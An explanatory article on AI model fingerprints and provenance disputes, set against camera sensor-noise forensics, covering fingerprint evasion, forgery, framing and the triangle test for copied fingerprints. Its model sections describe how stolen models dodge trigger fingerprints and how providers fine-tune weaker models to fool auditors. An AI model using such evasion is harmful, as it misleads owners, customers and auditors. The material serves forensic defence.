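# Forging AI model fingerprints: what camera sensor forensics shows about model provenance

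## What a fingerprint is evidence of, and how it can mislead

A model fingerprint is a measurable trait of an AI model that people use to work out where the model came from. The trait can be in the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds, or in its outputs, such as text. Developers look for fingerprints when they suspect somebody has copied a model without permission, and customers of online AI services use them to check which model they are paying for. Both want to know the model's provenance, meaning the true history of how its weights were produced, and a fingerprint is indirect evidence of that history.

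In June 2024, researchers at Tsinghua University accused a Stanford University team of basing its newly released model, Llama3-V, on MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, which Tsinghua had developed earlier with the company ModelBest. Their strongest evidence was that Llama3-V could read the Tsinghua Bamboo Slips, a collection of ancient texts, and made the same errors as the Tsinghua model. Liu Zhiyuan of the Tsinghua team said that his group had scanned and annotated the slips itself and had never published the data, according to Shine's *Stanford AI team apologizes for plagiarizing Chinese university's model*. Two of the Stanford developers apologised and admitted that their architecture was "very similar" to the Tsinghua model's, the South China Morning Post reported.

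In a second case, in January 2026, Ko Seok-hyun, who runs the Korean start-up Sionic AI, claimed that the Korean company Upstage's Solar Open 100B was derived from the Chinese company Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5-Air. Upstage was competing in a government programme that required entrants to train their models from scratch. Ko's evidence was a 96.8% similarity in some of the models' LayerNorm parameters, a small set of scaling factors inside each layer of the network. The day after the accusation, Upstage opened its complete training records at a live-streamed session, and Ko apologised the following day, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*.

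The similarity Ko found was real, but it was very weak evidence of a shared history. Ko had compared the two lists of scaling factors by cosine similarity, which treats each list as an arrow in space and measures how closely the arrows' directions match. LayerNorm factors are nearly all positive and cluster around a common value, so the arrows point roughly the same way whatever the models' history. If both lists have average m and standard deviation s, and their variations are unrelated, their cosine similarity is still about m²/(m² + s²). For m = 0.5 and s = 0.05, that is 0.99. Subtracting each list's average before comparing them removes this effect and gives the Pearson correlation. Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* reports a correlation of only about 0.01 between Solar and GLM. Microsoft's unrelated Phi model has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with GLM but a correlation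 of 0.02. INTELLECT-3, which its developers openly built from GLM-4.5-Air, has a correlation of almost exactly 1 with it.

The low correlation does not prove that Upstage trained Solar from scratch either. LayerNorm factors make up less than 0.0002% of a model that size, and Sionic AI itself concluded that the question cannot be settled from them. The training records were much better evidence.

### Copies, descendants and imitations

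For exact copies, a hash is a simpler test than any fingerprint. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and changing even one bit of the file gives, for all practical purposes, a different string. Two weight files with the same hash are therefore the same file. But people who reuse a model usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. In INTELLECT-3, fine-tuning altered over 90% of the LayerNorm values in the first three layers and only about 0.1% in the deepest ones, mostly by tiny amounts. Fingerprints are useful because changes like these barely affect the correlation, even though they change the hash.

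Distillation is harder to classify. A developer trains a new model on the answers of an existing one, which passes on behaviour but not weights. Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that OpenAI had accused the Chinese laboratory Moonshot of doing this on a wide scale. A distilled model may well resemble its teacher in its answers but not in its weights, so anyone who presents matching answers as proof of stolen weights has to rule out distillation first.

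The verifier is whoever runs the test and decides whether the fingerprint matches. With white-box access, the verifier can read the model's weights, as Ko could with Solar. With black-box access, the verifier can only send inputs and look at the outputs, which was enough for the bamboo slips test.

### Innocent reasons for a match

Models with no common ancestor can still resemble each other. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) notes that they give identical answers to many natural questions because they have learned many of the same public facts. Their developers may also use the same software. Digital Today reported that Upstage had borrowed open-source code for running Solar, but a developer can reuse such code without copying another model's weights.

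Training makes even unrelated models more alike. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared how seven models, none derived from another, internally represent the same 200 inputs. Every pair scored between 0.61 and 0.80, where 1 is a perfect match. REEF, an earlier fingerprinting method, treats scores below 0.5 as the sign of unrelated models, so it would not have classified any of these pairs as unrelated. Resetting all the weights to random values while keeping the architectures lowered the average score from 0.69 to 0.46. Architecture therefore accounts for some of the resemblance, and the rest probably comes from training on similar data for similar tasks.

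Shared mistakes are stronger evidence than shared correct answers that two models are related. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares pairs of models on obscure facts, using only questions that both models got wrong. Independently trained models almost never gave the same wrong answer, while models that shared weights did so on 30–55% of those questions. This is why the errors on the bamboo slips were so damaging to Llama3-V. Still, if the unpublished annotations had leaked, somebody could in principle have trained a separate model on them and reproduced the errors without using Tsinghua's weights. A match is also equally consistent with A descending from B, B from A, or both from a third model, and telling which happened requires dates and records.

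### Fingerprints, watermarks and signatures

An ordinary fingerprint is a by-product of how a model was made. A watermark is a mark that a developer deliberately puts into a model or its outputs to detect it later. In one common design, the developer nudges a language model towards words on a secret list, then counts how often those words appear in a suspect text.

A trigger-response fingerprint is a secret prompt paired with an expected answer. In *Construction-Driven Injection* (2026), the owner sends the prompt to a suspect model and checks whether the output begins with the expected answer. Many such pairs are watermarks, since the owner deliberately trains them into the model. The owner finds others by searching for prompts that produce an odd answer from the unmodified model.

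A developer computes a cryptographic signature from a file's hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Forging a signature without the private key is practically impossible, so a valid one is far stronger evidence than any correlation. It is also much narrower evidence, because it covers one exact file and shows only that the holder of the key vouched for it. The developer's signature on the original file is not valid for a fine-tuned copy, and a thief can sign stolen weights with their own key.

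### Evasion and forgery

An attacker may want to defeat a fingerprint test by making a true match disappear or a false match appear. Evasion, which hides or removes a true fingerprint so that the verifier misses the real source, has received most of the attention and often works. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks on ten published schemes for language models. The attacks evaded eight of the schemes every time and the other two 94% and 65% of the time. Some of the attacks are very simple. For example, some fingerprints rely on training a model to give a memorised answer to a trigger prompt. Whoever runs a stolen copy can keep the expected opening from appearing by having the model skip its most likely first words in every reply.

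Forgery makes an object carry the fingerprint of a source it did not come from. It can harm someone who did nothing wrong, whereas evasion harms the true owner. Protecting against one tends to weaken protection against the other, because a verifier who accepts looser matches to catch disguised copies also makes forgery easier.

One kind of forgery is framing, in which the forger plants a victim's fingerprint on something the victim did not make, so that the victim is blamed. For instance, a forger might imitate a company's watermark in harmful text. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) mentions such attacks as one reason to doubt watermarks.

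In passing off, the forger gives a cheap product the fingerprint of an expensive one and keeps the difference in price. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, describe a provider who advertises a strong model, serves a weaker one, and fine-tunes the weaker one to imitate the strong model on the kinds of questions auditors ask. The imitation doesn't have to be good in general, because customers pay for every query and so ask few. A provider may not need to fine-tune at all. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, found that when one model takes over a conversation from another, it picks up the earlier model's style. When DeepSeek replaced Claude Sonnet partway through a conversation, a text classifier's detection rate fell from 0.97 to 0.72.

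An accuser can make a false claim without altering the suspect model. The accuser crafts a fingerprint that fits both their own model and an innocent one, then presents the match as proof of theft. This gives them ownership of the innocent model, or at least a plausible lawsuit. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) showed that accusers can prepare such evidence before the innocent model exists. This defeats the safeguard of making the accuser file a commitment, a published value that fixes the secret fingerprint in advance without revealing it.

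### What a false-alarm rate measures

A test's false-alarm rate is the share of unrelated objects that it wrongly declares a match. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) reports results for a black-box test that compares models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On 770 pairs drawn from 56 public models, the test identified 87.8% of the related pairs at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

Dividing the first number by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 0.878/0.01, or about 88, which means a match is about 88 times as probable if the claimed origin is true as it is if the claim is false. Suppose a company screens 1,000 released models, ten of which descend from its own. The test should flag about nine of those ten and about ten of the other 990, so slightly more than half of the flagged models would be false matches. This happens even though a ratio of 88 is strong evidence, because the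 odds of descent before the test were only 1 to 99. If other evidence had already put the probability of descent at 50%, the same match would raise it to almost 99%.

Small samples are one reason to distrust such figures. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* reported a correlation of 0.927 between attention weights in Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B, where most pairs of models scored between 0.3 and 0.7, and concluded that Huawei had built its model from Alibaba's. Huawei denied this and said it had trained the model from scratch, according to The Decoder. The score stands out, but the comparison covered only twelve models, or 66 pairs, some of them between known relatives. That is too few to show whether unrelated models would score this high once in a hundred cases or once in a million. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) tries to make provenance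 testing more statistically rigorous, with a limit on false attributions that the user sets beforehand.

The 1% in the *Stemma* experiments is the rate of accidental matches among ordinary public models. *Stemma* expressly assumes that nobody has adapted the suspect model to the test, as a forger would. If a fraction q of the models that do not descend from the source are forgeries, and a forgery passes the test with probability s, the chance of a match without descent is (1 − q) × 0.01 + q × s. If one in twenty is a forgery and forgeries pass nine times out of ten, this comes to about 5.5%, and the likelihood ratio falls from 88 to 16. If forgery is the only serious alternative to descent, the ratio is 0.878/0.9, just under 1, and the match is essentially no evidence of descent. Testing ten thousand more unrelated models would make the 1% estimate very precise but would not help estimate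 q or s. Researchers can estimate s by trying to forge the fingerprint. No benchmark can measure q, because it depends on who stands to gain from a forgery in the particular case.

### The comparison with cameras

Image forensics has faced this contest for longer. The pixels of a camera sensor differ slightly in their sensitivity to light, in a fixed pattern called photo-response non-uniformity (PRNU), which examiners use to link photographs to cameras. Like model fingerprints, PRNU is a faint statistical trait that nobody put there to identify anything. Examiners match it by correlation, as Ko tried to do with LayerNorm factors. Photographers release samples of the fingerprint when they post pictures, as developers do when they publish weights or answer queries, and a forger can estimate the fingerprint from those samples just as an examiner can.

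The comparison between cameras and models is inexact in two ways. A forger who collects photographs can only estimate the sensor's pattern imperfectly, and doesn't have the sensor itself. Model weights are files, which anyone who obtains them can copy exactly. A forger who has the weights can measure any trait in them as precisely as the verifier can, so a test that looks for estimation errors may find nothing. Forgers with only black-box access are closer to the photographic case, because they too must work from samples.

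A sensor's pattern also stays much the same over the life of the camera, whereas anyone with a model's weights can keep training it. Even training done with no intent to deceive moves a model away from the original, so the verifier has to accept imperfect matches. A forger can train a model against a copy of the verifier's test until the model passes.

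## 2005–2010: sensor noise identifies cameras and is first copied

In 2005, Jan Lukáš, Jessica Fridrich and Miroslav Goljan of Binghamton University in New York began publishing a method for identifying the individual camera that took a digital photograph. Image files usually name the camera's make and model, but anyone can edit that label. The Binghamton method instead relies on PRNU, the sensor's fixed pattern of slightly unequal light sensitivity. Binghamton University reported that, in early tests, Fridrich's laboratory matched all 2,700 pictures from nine cameras to the right camera. By 2010, several research groups, including the inventors' own, had planted one camera's pattern in pictures from another.

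### The pattern in the sensor

A camera sensor is a grid of silicon pixels, each several thousandths of a millimetre across, that turn light into electric charge. Manufacturing makes some pixels slightly larger than others, and the silicon is not perfectly uniform, so neighbouring pixels produce slightly different amounts of charge from the same light. Fridrich (2009), in *Advanced Steganographic and Digital Forensic Methods*, describes these differences with a grid of numbers, K, with one entry per pixel. Under even light of intensity Y, and with no other noise, the sensor would register Y + YK. A pixel with a K of 0.01 reads 1% too high, which means 202 instead of 200 in bright light and 20.2 instead of 20 in dim light.

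The differences are usually smaller than that. Fridrich averaged 120 evenly lit, mid-grey images from a Canon G2, and the remaining variation between pixels was about half a percent of their brightness. The pattern is proportional to the light, so it almost vanishes in very dark areas. It is missing from overexposed areas, where every pixel has reached its maximum value.

Sensors have another fixed pattern, which comes from the small charge that pixels build up even in darkness. It makes a poorer fingerprint because it changes with temperature and exposure time, and some cameras subtract it automatically. A camera could remove PRNU too, by dividing each picture by an image of a uniformly lit scene. Astronomers routinely do this, which they call flat-fielding. Consumer cameras do not, because it is difficult to light the sensor evenly inside the camera, according to *Detecting Digital Image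 Forgeries Using Sensor Pattern Noise* (Lukáš, Fridrich and Goljan, 2006). PRNU therefore ends up in practically every picture a camera takes.

### Estimating the pattern from photographs

The scene in a photograph is far stronger than the PRNU, so the examiner has to remove it first. The examiner runs the image I through a denoising filter F and subtracts the result from the original, which leaves the noise residual W = I − F(I). Goljan, Fridrich and Chen, in *Sensor Noise Camera Identification* (2010), model this residual as

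W = aIK + noise,

where a is the share of the pattern that survives processing, which varies with the content of the image. The noise term includes random variation in the number of photons that reach each pixel, electronic noise from reading the sensor, and bits of the scene that the filter has missed. Highly textured areas such as foliage are the worst, because filters have trouble telling fine edges from noise.

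A single residual is mostly noise, but K is the same in every picture from the camera and the noise is not. Combining many residuals therefore strengthens the pattern relative to everything else. In their 2006 work on doctored images, Lukáš and his co-authors simply averaged the residuals of 300 pictures. The Binghamton group later adopted a more efficient estimator, which they apply to each pixel separately, adding up over all the pictures:

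K̂ = ΣWI / ΣI².

If a is treated as part of K, each picture provides an estimate of K equal to W/I. Estimates from dark pictures are poor because dividing by a small I magnifies the noise. The formula averages these ratios with weights I², so a picture where the pixel's brightness is 200 gets 16 times the weight of one where it is 50. If the noise is Gaussian and equally strong in every picture, K̂ is the maximum-likelihood estimate, meaning the value of K that makes the observed residuals most probable.

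Someone who has the camera can take ideal pictures for this purpose, such as out-of-focus shots of a bright, cloudy sky, but ordinary photographs also work. According to Fridrich, a good estimate requires 20 to 50 ordinary photographs, depending on the camera, or about half as many sky pictures.

The estimate also includes anything else that is the same in every picture, some of which is shared by all cameras of a given model. For example, most sensors record only one colour at each pixel, and the camera's software fills in the other two from neighbouring pixels, which leaves a regular pattern. JPEG compression and the circuits that carry signals off the sensor leave other patterns. These shared patterns cause false alarms because they make the estimates from two different cameras slightly correlated. Most are periodic, and examiners remove them by subtracting the average of each row and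 then of each column from K̂, often then applying a filter to suppress any that remain. Subtracting the averages from the LayerNorm factors of Solar and GLM served the same purpose. Fridrich notes that the discarded part is useful for identifying a camera's model.

### Correlation and peak-to-correlation energy

To test whether a camera took a new picture J, the examiner computes J's noise residual and correlates it with the pattern the camera should have left:

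ρ = corr(W_J, JK̂).

This is the Pearson correlation over all the pixels. The examiner multiplies K̂ by J because the pattern is stronger where the picture is brighter. If ρ is above a threshold, the examiner declares a match. Even a tiny correlation can be strong evidence because there are so many pixels. For unrelated random patterns on a four-megapixel sensor, chance correlations have a standard deviation of about 1/√4,000,000, or 0.0005, so a correlation of 0.01 is 20 standard deviations from zero.

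The same calculation on a small area can reveal tampering, because an object pasted in from elsewhere does not carry the part of the pattern that belongs there. Lukáš and colleagues used this method to detect the pasted area in each of six doctored photographs.

Simple correlation fails if somebody has cropped or resized the picture, since its pixels no longer line up with those of K̂. The examiner then has to try many sizes and positions and look for one where the correlation suddenly jumps. Peak-to-correlation energy (PCE) measures how far this peak stands out:

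PCE = ρ²(peak) / average of ρ² at positions away from the peak.

The square root of the PCE is the height of the peak in standard deviations of the background, so a PCE of 60 means a peak of about 7.7 standard deviations. Since the background comes from the same picture, the measure adjusts to how noisy that picture is. The threshold still has to rise with the number of positions searched, because each one is another chance for a coincidental match. Fridrich kept the theoretical false-alarm rate at one in 100,000 by using a threshold of about 45 for pictures shrunk to 90% of their original size and 56 for pictures shrunk to 30%.

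True matches usually score far above these thresholds. After Fridrich shrank five Canon G2 pictures to 80% of their size, their PCE values ranged from about 2,300 for a richly textured scene to 73,000 for a bright, smooth one. Heavy JPEG compression reduced the values to between 222 and 763, still enough for a match. At 30% of the original size, even moderate compression made the method fail.

### Error rates

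Fridrich also ran a larger test on 720 pictures that the Canon G2 had taken over four years, each cropped at random, shrunk by up to half and compressed. The method missed only two, both highly textured. None of 915 pictures from more than 100 other cameras produced a false alarm, and the highest PCE among them was 42.5. But 915 pictures are far too few to verify a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, and Fridrich considered it infeasible to take the millions needed.

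The group solved this problem by using photos that people had already posted to Flickr. *Large Scale Test of Sensor Fingerprint Camera Identification* (Goljan, Fridrich and Filler, 2009) tested over a million of them, from 6,896 cameras of 150 models. With a PCE threshold of 60, the test missed 2.4% of the true matches and had a false-alarm rate of 0.0024%, or about one in 42,000. A match therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.976/0.000024, or roughly 40,000, compared with 88 for the *Stemma* test of language models.

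The false-alarm rate is very low, but much higher than chance alone would produce. If the residuals of unrelated pictures were ideal random noise, a PCE of 60 would occur at any one position about five times in 10¹⁵. Searching four million positions would raise this to about two in 100 million, and the observed rate is over a thousand times higher than that. Some of the excess probably comes from traces that cameras of the same model share and that the clean-up did not fully remove. Flickr accounts are also an imperfect guide to who used which camera. If a user owned two cameras of the same model, pictures from one could be counted as failures to recognise the other. The researchers therefore described their results as a lower bound on the method's performance.

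### How many pictures a good estimate takes

The quality of an estimate, q, is its correlation with the true pattern K. Suppose that in the residual of one picture the pattern has s times the energy of the noise, where energy means the sum of the squared values. Combining N similar pictures reduces the noise energy by a factor of N, which gives

q = 1/√(1 + 1/(Ns)).

For example, if s = 0.02, the noise in each residual has 50 times the energy of the pattern. Twenty pictures then give a q of about 0.53, 50 give 0.71 and 200 give 0.89, but reaching 0.99 would take almost 2,500.

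Having the camera greatly reduces the number of pictures needed. Goljan and colleagues reached a q of 0.806 with 15 pictures of an evenly lit surface, which implies an s of about 0.12 for each picture. Reaching the same q with ordinary photographs at s = 0.02 would take about 93.

An examiner can use a much worse estimate than that and still identify a camera. If the noise is random, the expected PCE for a picture with n pixels is roughly n × q² × s/(1 + s). For a four-megapixel picture and the estimate from 20 photographs, this is about 22,000, which is hundreds of times the threshold. It falls to about 1,500 if the examiner has only one photograph to compare with.

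Comparisons between single photographs are much less dependable, because compression destroys part of the pattern in both. Fridrich tested 45 pairs of uncompressed pictures from a Canon Rebel XT and recognised 91% as coming from the same camera. After JPEG compression at quality 75, the rate fell to 4%. For a Canon S40 it stayed at 100%, so the number of photographs an examiner needs depends heavily on the camera.

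A forger who downloads 50 of somebody's photographs can apply the same formula as an examiner and get the same K̂. The forger doesn't have to write the software, because the laboratory offers its Matlab and Python code for download on Binghamton University's *Camera Fingerprint* page.

### Planting a copied fingerprint

Goljan and colleagues describe the attack with two characters. Eve wants to frame Alice, so she takes a picture J with a different camera and makes it appear to come from Alice's. She estimates the fingerprint of Alice's camera from photographs Alice has posted online, and then changes every pixel of J according to

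J′ = J(1 + αK̂),

rounding the results to whole numbers between 0 and 255. Here α sets the strength of the planted pattern. With α = 1, a pixel with a value of 200 and a K̂ of 0.005 becomes 201. Eve could also add αK̂ without multiplying it by J, but then the pattern would be as strong in the shadows as in the highlights, unlike real PRNU. Either version can get past the detector, and the forged pictures in the Binghamton experiments looked identical to the originals.

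Choosing α is the difficult part. If α is too small, the picture will not match Alice's camera, but too large a value will make the correlation suspiciously high, because an examiner can predict roughly what it should be from the picture's brightness, texture and overexposed areas. An α of 1 is a natural starting point, but the denoising filter removes some of the pattern along with the scene, so K̂ tends to understate K and Eve may need a somewhat higher value. She can use the examiner's prediction method to set α or, as Goljan and colleagues did, find one of Alice's photographs with similar content and adjust α until J′ gives a similar correlation.

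Eve must also avoid leaving other clues. If she saves the picture with JPEG settings that Alice's camera does not use, Alice can show that it did not come straight from her camera. The way the software filled in the missing colours can reveal that the picture came from a different model. Eve can avoid both problems by taking J with a camera of the same model as Alice's. That camera's own PRNU will still be in the picture, but Alice can make little use of it if she has never seen the camera or any other picture from it. Goljan and colleagues assume that Eve destroys the camera afterwards.

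A poor estimate of the fingerprint barely affects the detector. In the example with s = 0.02, an estimate from 20 photographs contains errors with 2.5 times the energy of the true pattern, and Eve plants these errors along with the pattern. But J′ already contains ordinary noise with 50 times the energy of the pattern, so if Eve plants the pattern at its natural strength, the errors lower the correlation with the true K only from 0.140 to 0.137. The correlation varies much more than this between photographs from a single camera. However, the errors contain traces of the photographs Eve used, and the triangle test checks for these traces.

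### The first demonstrations

Lukáš, Fridrich and Goljan set out their identification method in the journal article *Digital Camera Identification from Sensor Pattern Noise* (2006), where they also demonstrated that a sensor's noise pattern can be copied. A threshold detector checks only whether a picture contains enough of the right pattern, so it cannot distinguish a pattern the sensor left from one somebody added later.

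Thomas Gloe, Matthias Kirchner, Antje Winkler and Rainer Böhme went further in *Can We Trust Digital Image Forensics?* (2007) by combining evasion with forgery. They adapted flat-fielding to divide the true camera's pattern out of a picture, then reversed the procedure to multiply in another camera's pattern. This is less practical than Eve's method because it needs pictures of a uniformly lit scene from the cameras involved. Flat-fielding also works properly only on the sensor's raw output, as Lukáš and colleagues had pointed out, so a forger who starts from finished photographs can only approximate it.

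Martin Steinebach and colleagues attacked a way of identifying mobile-phone cameras in *Cell Phone Camera Ballistics* (2010) and proposed a possible countermeasure. This extended the problem to cheap cameras that many people carry everywhere. They also asked whether a judge could trust a detector that could be manipulated this way.

Gloe's group argued that most researchers in image forensics had neglected opponents who know how the methods work. They distinguished a method's reliability, or how well it copes with ordinary processing such as compression and resizing, from its security, or how well it withstands deliberate attempts to make it fail. Two members of the group, Böhme and Kirchner, later surveyed such attacks in *Counter-Forensics* (2012), which defines the subject as "the art and science of impeding and misleading forensic analyses of digital images".

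The Flickr error rates measure reliability among people who had no reason to plant another camera's fingerprint in their pictures. Somebody who wants to frame Alice has a reason. If one in a thousand of the pictures that did not come from her camera is a forgery good enough to pass, the likelihood ratio of a match falls from about 40,000 to about 950.

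## 2010–2011: the triangle test for copied fingerprints

In January 2010, Goljan and colleagues presented a test that can expose a copied camera fingerprint. They published a fuller version in 2011 as the journal article *Defending against Fingerprint-Copy Attack in Sensor-Based Camera Identification*. The test is for someone like Alice, whose camera matches a picture she did not take.

Several of the researchers' earlier ideas had failed. In one, Alice would display the suspect picture on a monitor, photograph the screen with her own camera and compare the sensor pattern in the two pictures area by area. But the fine detail in the new photograph is likely to differ a lot from that in the original, and the screen's pixel grid interferes with the sensor's. The researchers made progress when they considered what data Eve would have. In most cases she has only the photographs Alice has made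 public, and Alice has those too.

### The trace of each source photograph

Eve's fingerprint estimate is a weighted average of noise residuals, which contain noise as well as the sensor pattern. If she averages 50 photographs, each one's noise remains in the average at about a fiftieth of its original strength. When she adds the average to another picture, she adds faint copies of the noise from all 50 photographs along with the pattern.

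A picture that Alice really took normally shares only PRNU with her other photographs, because the rest of the noise is different each time. A forgery shares PRNU and some extra noise with each photograph Eve used, so its residual correlates with theirs more strongly than PRNU alone would explain.

Fridrich, in *Sensor Defects in Digital Image Forensic*, gives a formula for β, the factor by which this extra noise raises the correlation. If the pictures are evenly bright and Eve plants the pattern at its natural strength, the formula simplifies to

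β ≈ 1 + 1/(Ns),

where N is the number of photographs Eve used and s is the energy of the pattern divided by the energy of the noise in one residual. The excess shrinks as 1/N because each photograph's noise enters the average with a weight of about 1/N, while the pattern is the same in every photograph and keeps its full strength. With s = 0.02, β is 3.5 for 20 photographs, 2 for 50, 1.5 for 100 and 1.25 for 200.

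This simplified β equals 1/q², where q is the quality of Eve's estimate, so the test in effect detects her estimation errors. An estimate from 20 photographs is easily good enough to pass the identification test, but it makes the forgery correlate with its sources 3.5 times as strongly as it should. Eve needs far more photographs to get past the triangle test than to pass the identification test.

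### How the test works

Alice starts by making her own estimate of the fingerprint, K̂_A, from photographs that Eve cannot have used. She can simply take new ones. Then she goes through the photographs Eve might have used. For each candidate I and the suspect picture J′, she calculates three correlations:

- corr(W_I, W_J′), between the residuals of the two pictures
- corr(W_I, K̂_A), between the candidate's residual and her fingerprint
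- corr(W_J′, K̂_A), between the suspect picture's residual and her fingerprint

These are the three sides of the triangle that gives the test its name. The last two measure how strongly the camera's pattern is present in each picture, which lets Alice predict the first. If both residuals have a correlation of 0.1 with the true pattern and have nothing else in common, they should have a correlation of about 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 with each other. The full prediction is

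ĉ = corr(W_I, K̂_A) × corr(W_J′, K̂_A) × μ/q²,

where q is now the quality of Alice's estimate. Errors in her estimate lower both measured correlations by a factor of q, and dividing by q² corrects for this. If q is 0.56, she measures 0.056 instead of 0.1 each time, and 0.056²/0.56² is 0.01 again.

The mutual-content factor, μ, takes account of where each picture is bright. PRNU is proportional to brightness, so two pictures that are bright in the same places have a strong pattern in the same places, and their residuals are more alike. Alice divides both pictures into N_B blocks and calculates

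μ = N_B × Σ(a_I I × a_J′ J′) / (Σ a_I I × Σ a_J′ J′).

The sums run over the blocks. In each block, I and J′ are the average brightnesses of the two pictures, and a_I and a_J′ are the shares of the pattern that survived processing. She estimates these shares from the block's correlation with K̂_A. If each picture has two blocks, one of brightness 100 and one of 200, and processing removed none of the pattern, μ is 1.11 when the bright blocks are in the same position and 0.89 when they aren't.

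The prediction is only approximate, so Alice calibrates it on innocent images, meaning photographs from her camera that Eve definitely did not use. She plots the measured correlation c of each one with J′ against the predicted correlation ĉ and fits a straight line,

c = λĉ + c₀.

For some pictures, the slope λ is greater than 1. Fridrich thinks this is most likely because the usual clean-up did not remove some patterns shared between cameras. The value of q is also unimportant, because a wrong q multiplies every prediction by the same number and fitting λ compensates for it.

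For each candidate, Alice then calculates the deviation from the line, d = c − λĉ − c₀. The deviations of innocent images nearly follow a bell curve centered on zero, though for some suspect pictures large deviations are more common than a bell curve predicts. The researchers therefore fitted a Student's t-distribution, which has heavier tails. Alice uses the fitted curve to choose a threshold that an innocent image would exceed only, say, once in 1,000 times, and concludes that Eve used any candidate above it. She cannot calculate in advance how many of Eve's source photographs will exceed the threshold, because that depends on choices only Eve knows.

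### Testing photographs one at a time

In the 2011 experiment, Alice's camera was a four-megapixel Canon G2 and Eve's was a Canon A520 with the same resolution. The researchers deliberately favoured Eve. She used the best fingerprint estimator they knew of and lightly denoised each A520 picture to weaken that camera's own pattern. She also set the strength α so that the forgery matched Alice's camera exactly as well as a genuine picture with the same content would. Li, Luo and colleagues (2017), in *Anti-Forensics of Camera Identification and the Triangle Test by Improved Fingerprint-Copy Attack*, object that a real forger could not set α this way without knowing the true fingerprint. Fridrich answers that Eve might find the right strength by luck, and that a defence should allow for this.

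Alice had only 15 pictures of blue sky, which gave her a q of 0.56. Using 70 pictures made almost no difference, so Alice does not need a better estimate than Eve's. She calibrated the test on 358 photographs taken with the G2 over about four years.

The researchers forged six randomly chosen A520 pictures, using fingerprints estimated from 20, 50, 100 and 200 of Alice's photographs. Eve's forgeries changed a typical pixel by about one brightness level out of 255. The table shows the share of Eve's source photographs that the test identified, with the range across the six forgeries.

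| Photographs Eve used | Identified at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 | Identified at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 95–100% | 95–100% |
| 50 | 64–94% | 42–90% |
| 100 | 21–63% | 8–44% |
| 200 | 3–15% | 0–6% |

The rates fall faster than 1/N at the end because the test counts only deviations above a threshold. On a bell curve, the threshold for one false alarm in 1,000 is about 3.1 standard deviations above zero. If source photographs deviate by 3.1 standard deviations on average, the test identifies half of them. If Eve doubles N, the average deviation halves to about 1.55, and the test identifies 6%. The rate for the second forgery fell similarly, from 40% at N = 100 to 5% at N = 200.

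The content of the forged picture also mattered. Overexposed sky filled 26% of the third picture. A real sensor leaves no pattern in overexposed areas, and Alice's estimates of how much of the pattern survived are wrong there. She can leave the sky out, but then she has fewer pixels to work with. If Eve carelessly plants the pattern in the sky too, Alice can use it as direct evidence of forgery.

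The fourth picture had the lowest rates in almost every column. The denoising filter extracts PRNU easily from smooth scenes like this one, so Eve could match a genuine picture with a weaker planted pattern. At N = 20, her pattern had about a third of the energy it had in most of the other pictures.

Planting the fingerprint at a lower strength α also reduces the noise that gives Eve away. The excess correlation is proportional to α/N, so halving the strength helps her about as much as doubling her collection of photographs. If the examiner checks only whether the match is above a threshold, Eve can weaken the fingerprint much more. In the example with s = 0.02, a genuine picture has a PCE of about 22,000. PCE is proportional to α², so a forgery at a tenth of the natural strength would still score about 220, well above the usual threshold of 60. Its excess correlation at N = 20 would be about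 the same as that of a full-strength forgery at N = 200, where the triangle test finds few of the sources. An examiner can guard against this by also checking whether the match is as strong as the picture's content predicts.

### Testing many photographs together

Fridrich puts the limit for testing photographs one at a time at about N = 100. Above that limit, the combined results can still be strong evidence. If Alice has all 200 photographs Eve used, a detection rate of 3–15% means the test flags 6 to 30 of them. If Eve had used none of them, the test would flag 0.2 on average.

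The pooled version of the test uses this by looking at all the deviations together, including those below the threshold. It no longer tells Alice which photographs Eve used, only whether some of them are in the group. Barni, Santoyo García and Tondi (2018), in *An Improved Statistic for the Pooled Triangle Test against PRNU-Copy Attack*, write the original 2011 statistic for a group of k candidates as

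L = Σ log f(d_i),

where f is the distribution of deviations that Alice fitted to the innocent images. L is therefore a measure of how probable the observed deviations would be if Eve had used none of the candidates. If L is too low, Alice concludes that the picture is a forgery. When f is a bell curve, this amounts to adding up the squared deviations. Barni and colleagues point out a weakness in this statistic: squaring treats an unusually low correlation as just as suspicious as an unusually high one, although Eve's use of a photograph only tends to raise it.

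The power of the pooled test depends heavily on how many of the candidates Eve used. Goljan, Fridrich and Chen worked with groups of 60. Suppose the false-alarm rate is one in 1,000 and each source photograph deviates by 1.5 standard deviations on average, so the individual test would rarely find it. On the bell-curve model, the pooled test would detect the forgery almost every time if Eve had used all 60 photographs, about 93% of the time if she had used 30, and about 3% of the time if she had used only six.

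According to Fridrich, the pooled test can work even when Eve has used more than 300 photographs, but it becomes less reliable as the number of candidates grows relative to N. For example, if Alice has published 5,000 photographs and Eve used 50, a random group of 60 would contain none of Eve's sources more than half the time. Alice would do better to test all 5,000 individually. At the detection rates in the table, she should find 32 to 47 of the 50 and wrongly flag about five that Eve did not use.

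### Comparing two forgeries

Eve may forge several pictures to make her case against Alice more convincing. Alice can then expose her in another way, even without any of the photographs Eve used, by running the same test with a second forgery in place of the candidate photograph. If Eve planted the same fingerprint estimate in both pictures, they share its errors as well as the PRNU.

For their 2010 paper, Goljan and colleagues paired each of six forgeries with 147 others that carried the same estimate. At a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000, this version detected 73–95% of the pairs when Eve had used 20 photographs and 28–79% when she had used 100. In the same experiments, the individual test identified 95–100% of the source photographs when she had used 20, but only 6–61% when she had used 100.

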